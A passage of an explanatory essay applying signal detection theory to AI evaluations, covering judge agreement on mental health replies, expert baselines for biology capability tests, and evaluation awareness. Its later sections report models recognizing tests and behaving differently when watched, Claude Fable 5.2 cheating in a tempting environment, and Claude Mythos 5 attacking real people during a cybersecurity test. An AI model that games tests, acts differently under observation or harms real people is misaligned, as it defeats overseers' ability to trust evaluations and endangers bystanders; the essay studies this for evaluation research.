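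| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| The other clinician | 13 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.61 |

Each d′ has a standard error of nearly half a unit, so the table can't show who is best at recognizing overconfidence. All five judges were more reluctant to flag replies than the first, stricter clinician. The second clinician's results resemble those of Gemini and Grok, and Grok flagged slightly more replies than the second clinician. Afrasyab's conclusion that AI judges are more permissive than clinicians is therefore much better supported by the comparison with the first clinician than with the second.

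Adding more AI judges did not solve the problem. All four AI judges passed the same 31 replies, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of them and the other accepted 84%.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much wider disagreement between experts. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlations were between .09 and .30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their ratings of these responses were on average .60 of a point from their shared mean, compared with .46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

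The experts were least consistent on some of the most dangerous topics, although the difference was only about a seventh of a point. The low correlations may also exaggerate the disagreement. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 are on average .44 of a point from their mean, so the typical disagreement was not much larger than one psychiatrist differing from the other two by one point. If most responses were of similar quality, even such small disagreements would produce a low correlation.

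Some of the disagreement was about which standard to apply. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for how well they made the AI's limits clear, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The average of their scores reflects neither standard. Adding raters can't settle whether the reminder should be required, so whoever runs the test has to decide.

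Detailed instructions may explain why the clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed so much more. They filled in a form with 30 specific items and got feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, cites agreement of at least .77 between experts and AI judges as a reason to trust the automated ratings. That is reasonable evidence that the AI judges apply the form much as clinicians do, but it can't show that the form's criteria for good behaviour are correct. The main alpha also weights all disagreements equally, so rating a dangerous response as ideal counts the same as rating a mediocre one as ideal.

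### Expert baselines for dangerous capabilities

In tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluators often use experts' scores to set the level at which a model becomes a concern. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI model Beam, therefore treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

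The report gives an expert baseline of 31% for a similar test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. All the models in the comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. Whether this gap shows that the models know more than experts depends on how the 31% was obtained.

The report attributes the 31% figure to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and says it is above the median score of expert biologists. That could mean a score just above the median or one that few experts reached. Readers would need the number of experts and the spread of their scores to tell which, and the STREAM reporting standard says to report both.

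**Items.** Each expert answered questions chosen to fit their own field, while the models answered the full set. This probably favoured the experts. But the questions may also be harder in some fields than in others, and then the two scores differ partly because of the questions. Evaluators could avoid this by scoring the model on exactly the questions each expert answered and reporting how many experts it beat.

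The mix of questions also affects what a baseline measures. Only 304 of the 3,773 questions in FUSE's knowledge test concern specific hazards, and the rest cover the science someone would need to learn first. If experts took the whole test, their score would mostly reflect their knowledge of general biology and chemistry.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how experts took several biology benchmarks. Each question listed four to ten statements, and the experts had to identify all the true ones. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

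This format makes scores look low and differences look large. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will get a seven-statement question entirely right only 32% of the time. With 92% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 56%. The gap between 31% and the models' scores could therefore come from a fairly small difference in knowledge of the individual statements.

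Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. On a longer virology task, the same study gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer, so a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it declined to share it. In the second case, someone who got around the refusals would have access to a more capable model than the score suggests. Jin and colleagues had a related problem when measuring resistance to pressure. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, probably because a separate filter had removed the reply, and FUSE counts an empty reply as a successful defence. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 overall, but 72.8 on conversations in which it gave at least one visible reply. The overall score describes the service customers get, while the lower score is closer to the behaviour of the model itself.

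An expert who answers only a few questions may score well by luck, which matters when evaluators set a threshold near the top of the experts' range. For example, OpenAI's 31% virology threshold is close to the 80th percentile of the virologists who took that test. If each virologist had answered 20 questions, with the same 22% chance (the group's mean score) of getting each one right, luck alone would put the 80th percentile at 30%, even though all of them were equally knowledgeable. This noise raises the threshold and so makes models look safer. It has much less effect on a threshold at the mean or the median.

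For the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even the lowest-scoring model was 17 points above the 31% reference, so a moderate error in that figure would not change the result. The evidence supports the claim that these models outscore a typical expert, working without AI, on written questions about laboratory problems. It can't show how much a model would help an untrained person do the work in a laboratory. And since every model in the comparison scored above the reference, the reference no longer helps evaluators tell which of them is more dangerous.

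### Recognizing tests

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators try to measure how often models recognize tests. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

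All those cases were tests. If tests are the signal items and ordinary use the noise items, 96% is a hit rate. Judging how well the model recognizes tests also requires knowing how often it flags ordinary use as a possible test.

| Suspects a test during tests | Suspects a test in ordinary use | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 5% | 3.40 | −0.05 |
| 96% | 50% | 1.75 | −0.88 |
| 96% | 96% | 0 | −1.75 |

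In the first row, the model is excellent at recognizing tests. In the last row, it can't recognize them and treats everything as a possible test. A model like the first could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, while a model like the last might behave the same everywhere, in which case its test results would be a good guide to its ordinary behaviour.

Tests are also rare compared with ordinary use. If 1% of a model's conversations are tests, a model with the rates in the second row will be wrong about 98% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test.

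In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model was right that it was in a test, but the people were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's stated beliefs about its situation therefore don't reliably predict what it will do.

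The rate depends on what counts as awareness, too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores 6 or more, meaning that the model's awareness of a test influenced something it chose to do. AISI's 96% covers cases in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. The two organisations also used different tests, so the figures don't contradict each other. If Anthropic scored transcripts of ordinary use in the same way, it could draw an ROC curve from the ten-point scale.

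peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, illustrates how hard it is to interpret behaviour without this information. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%).

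The post originally called the model "very, very paranoid", but peralice later became less sure and changed the title. In signal detection terms, a paranoid model has a low criterion and an aware one has a high d′. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the added sentence tells the model that it is in a test, so the model doesn't have to recognize this itself. The experiment does show that being told about a test changes the model's behavior. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that it was not equally wary everywhere. However, one task is very weak evidence.

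*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) contains both kinds of item, with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, including chats and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it comes from a test, and the score is the share of answers that point to a test. All twelve models could tell tests from ordinary use, but none came close to doing so perfectly. The area under the ROC curve ranged from .76 to .89, which corresponds to a d′ between 1.0 and 1.7 if the scores for both kinds of transcript follow bell curves of equal width.

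The area under the curve leaves out the criterion, so it can't predict how often a model will suspect a test in ordinary use. In another of the paper's experiments, six models judged transcripts based on real coding sessions, and about half of their answers wrongly indicated a test. The second row of the table above may therefore be closer to the truth than the first, although asking models directly probably makes them more suspicious.

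That experiment also revealed a problem with the noise items. All six models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. A researcher who took the ordinary transcripts mainly from Claude would therefore find fewer false alarms than one who took them from GPT or Gemini models, and could rank the same judges differently. Li and colleagues recommend using ordinary transcripts from the same family of models as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for when too few are available.

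Their method measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it would think of the possibility unprompted during a task, which is closer to what AISI's 96% describes. A model could do well on one and poorly on the other.

To find out whether models recognize tests better than people do, researchers would have to give people the same test and non-test transcripts. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model from a list of 20, because a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to .08. People should get an equivalent advantage, such as practice on that same fifth with the right answers shown afterwards. A professional designer of AI tests would notice signs that an ordinary chatbot user would miss, and is the better comparison if the aim is to learn whether a test could be made so realistic that a model would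 not recognize it.
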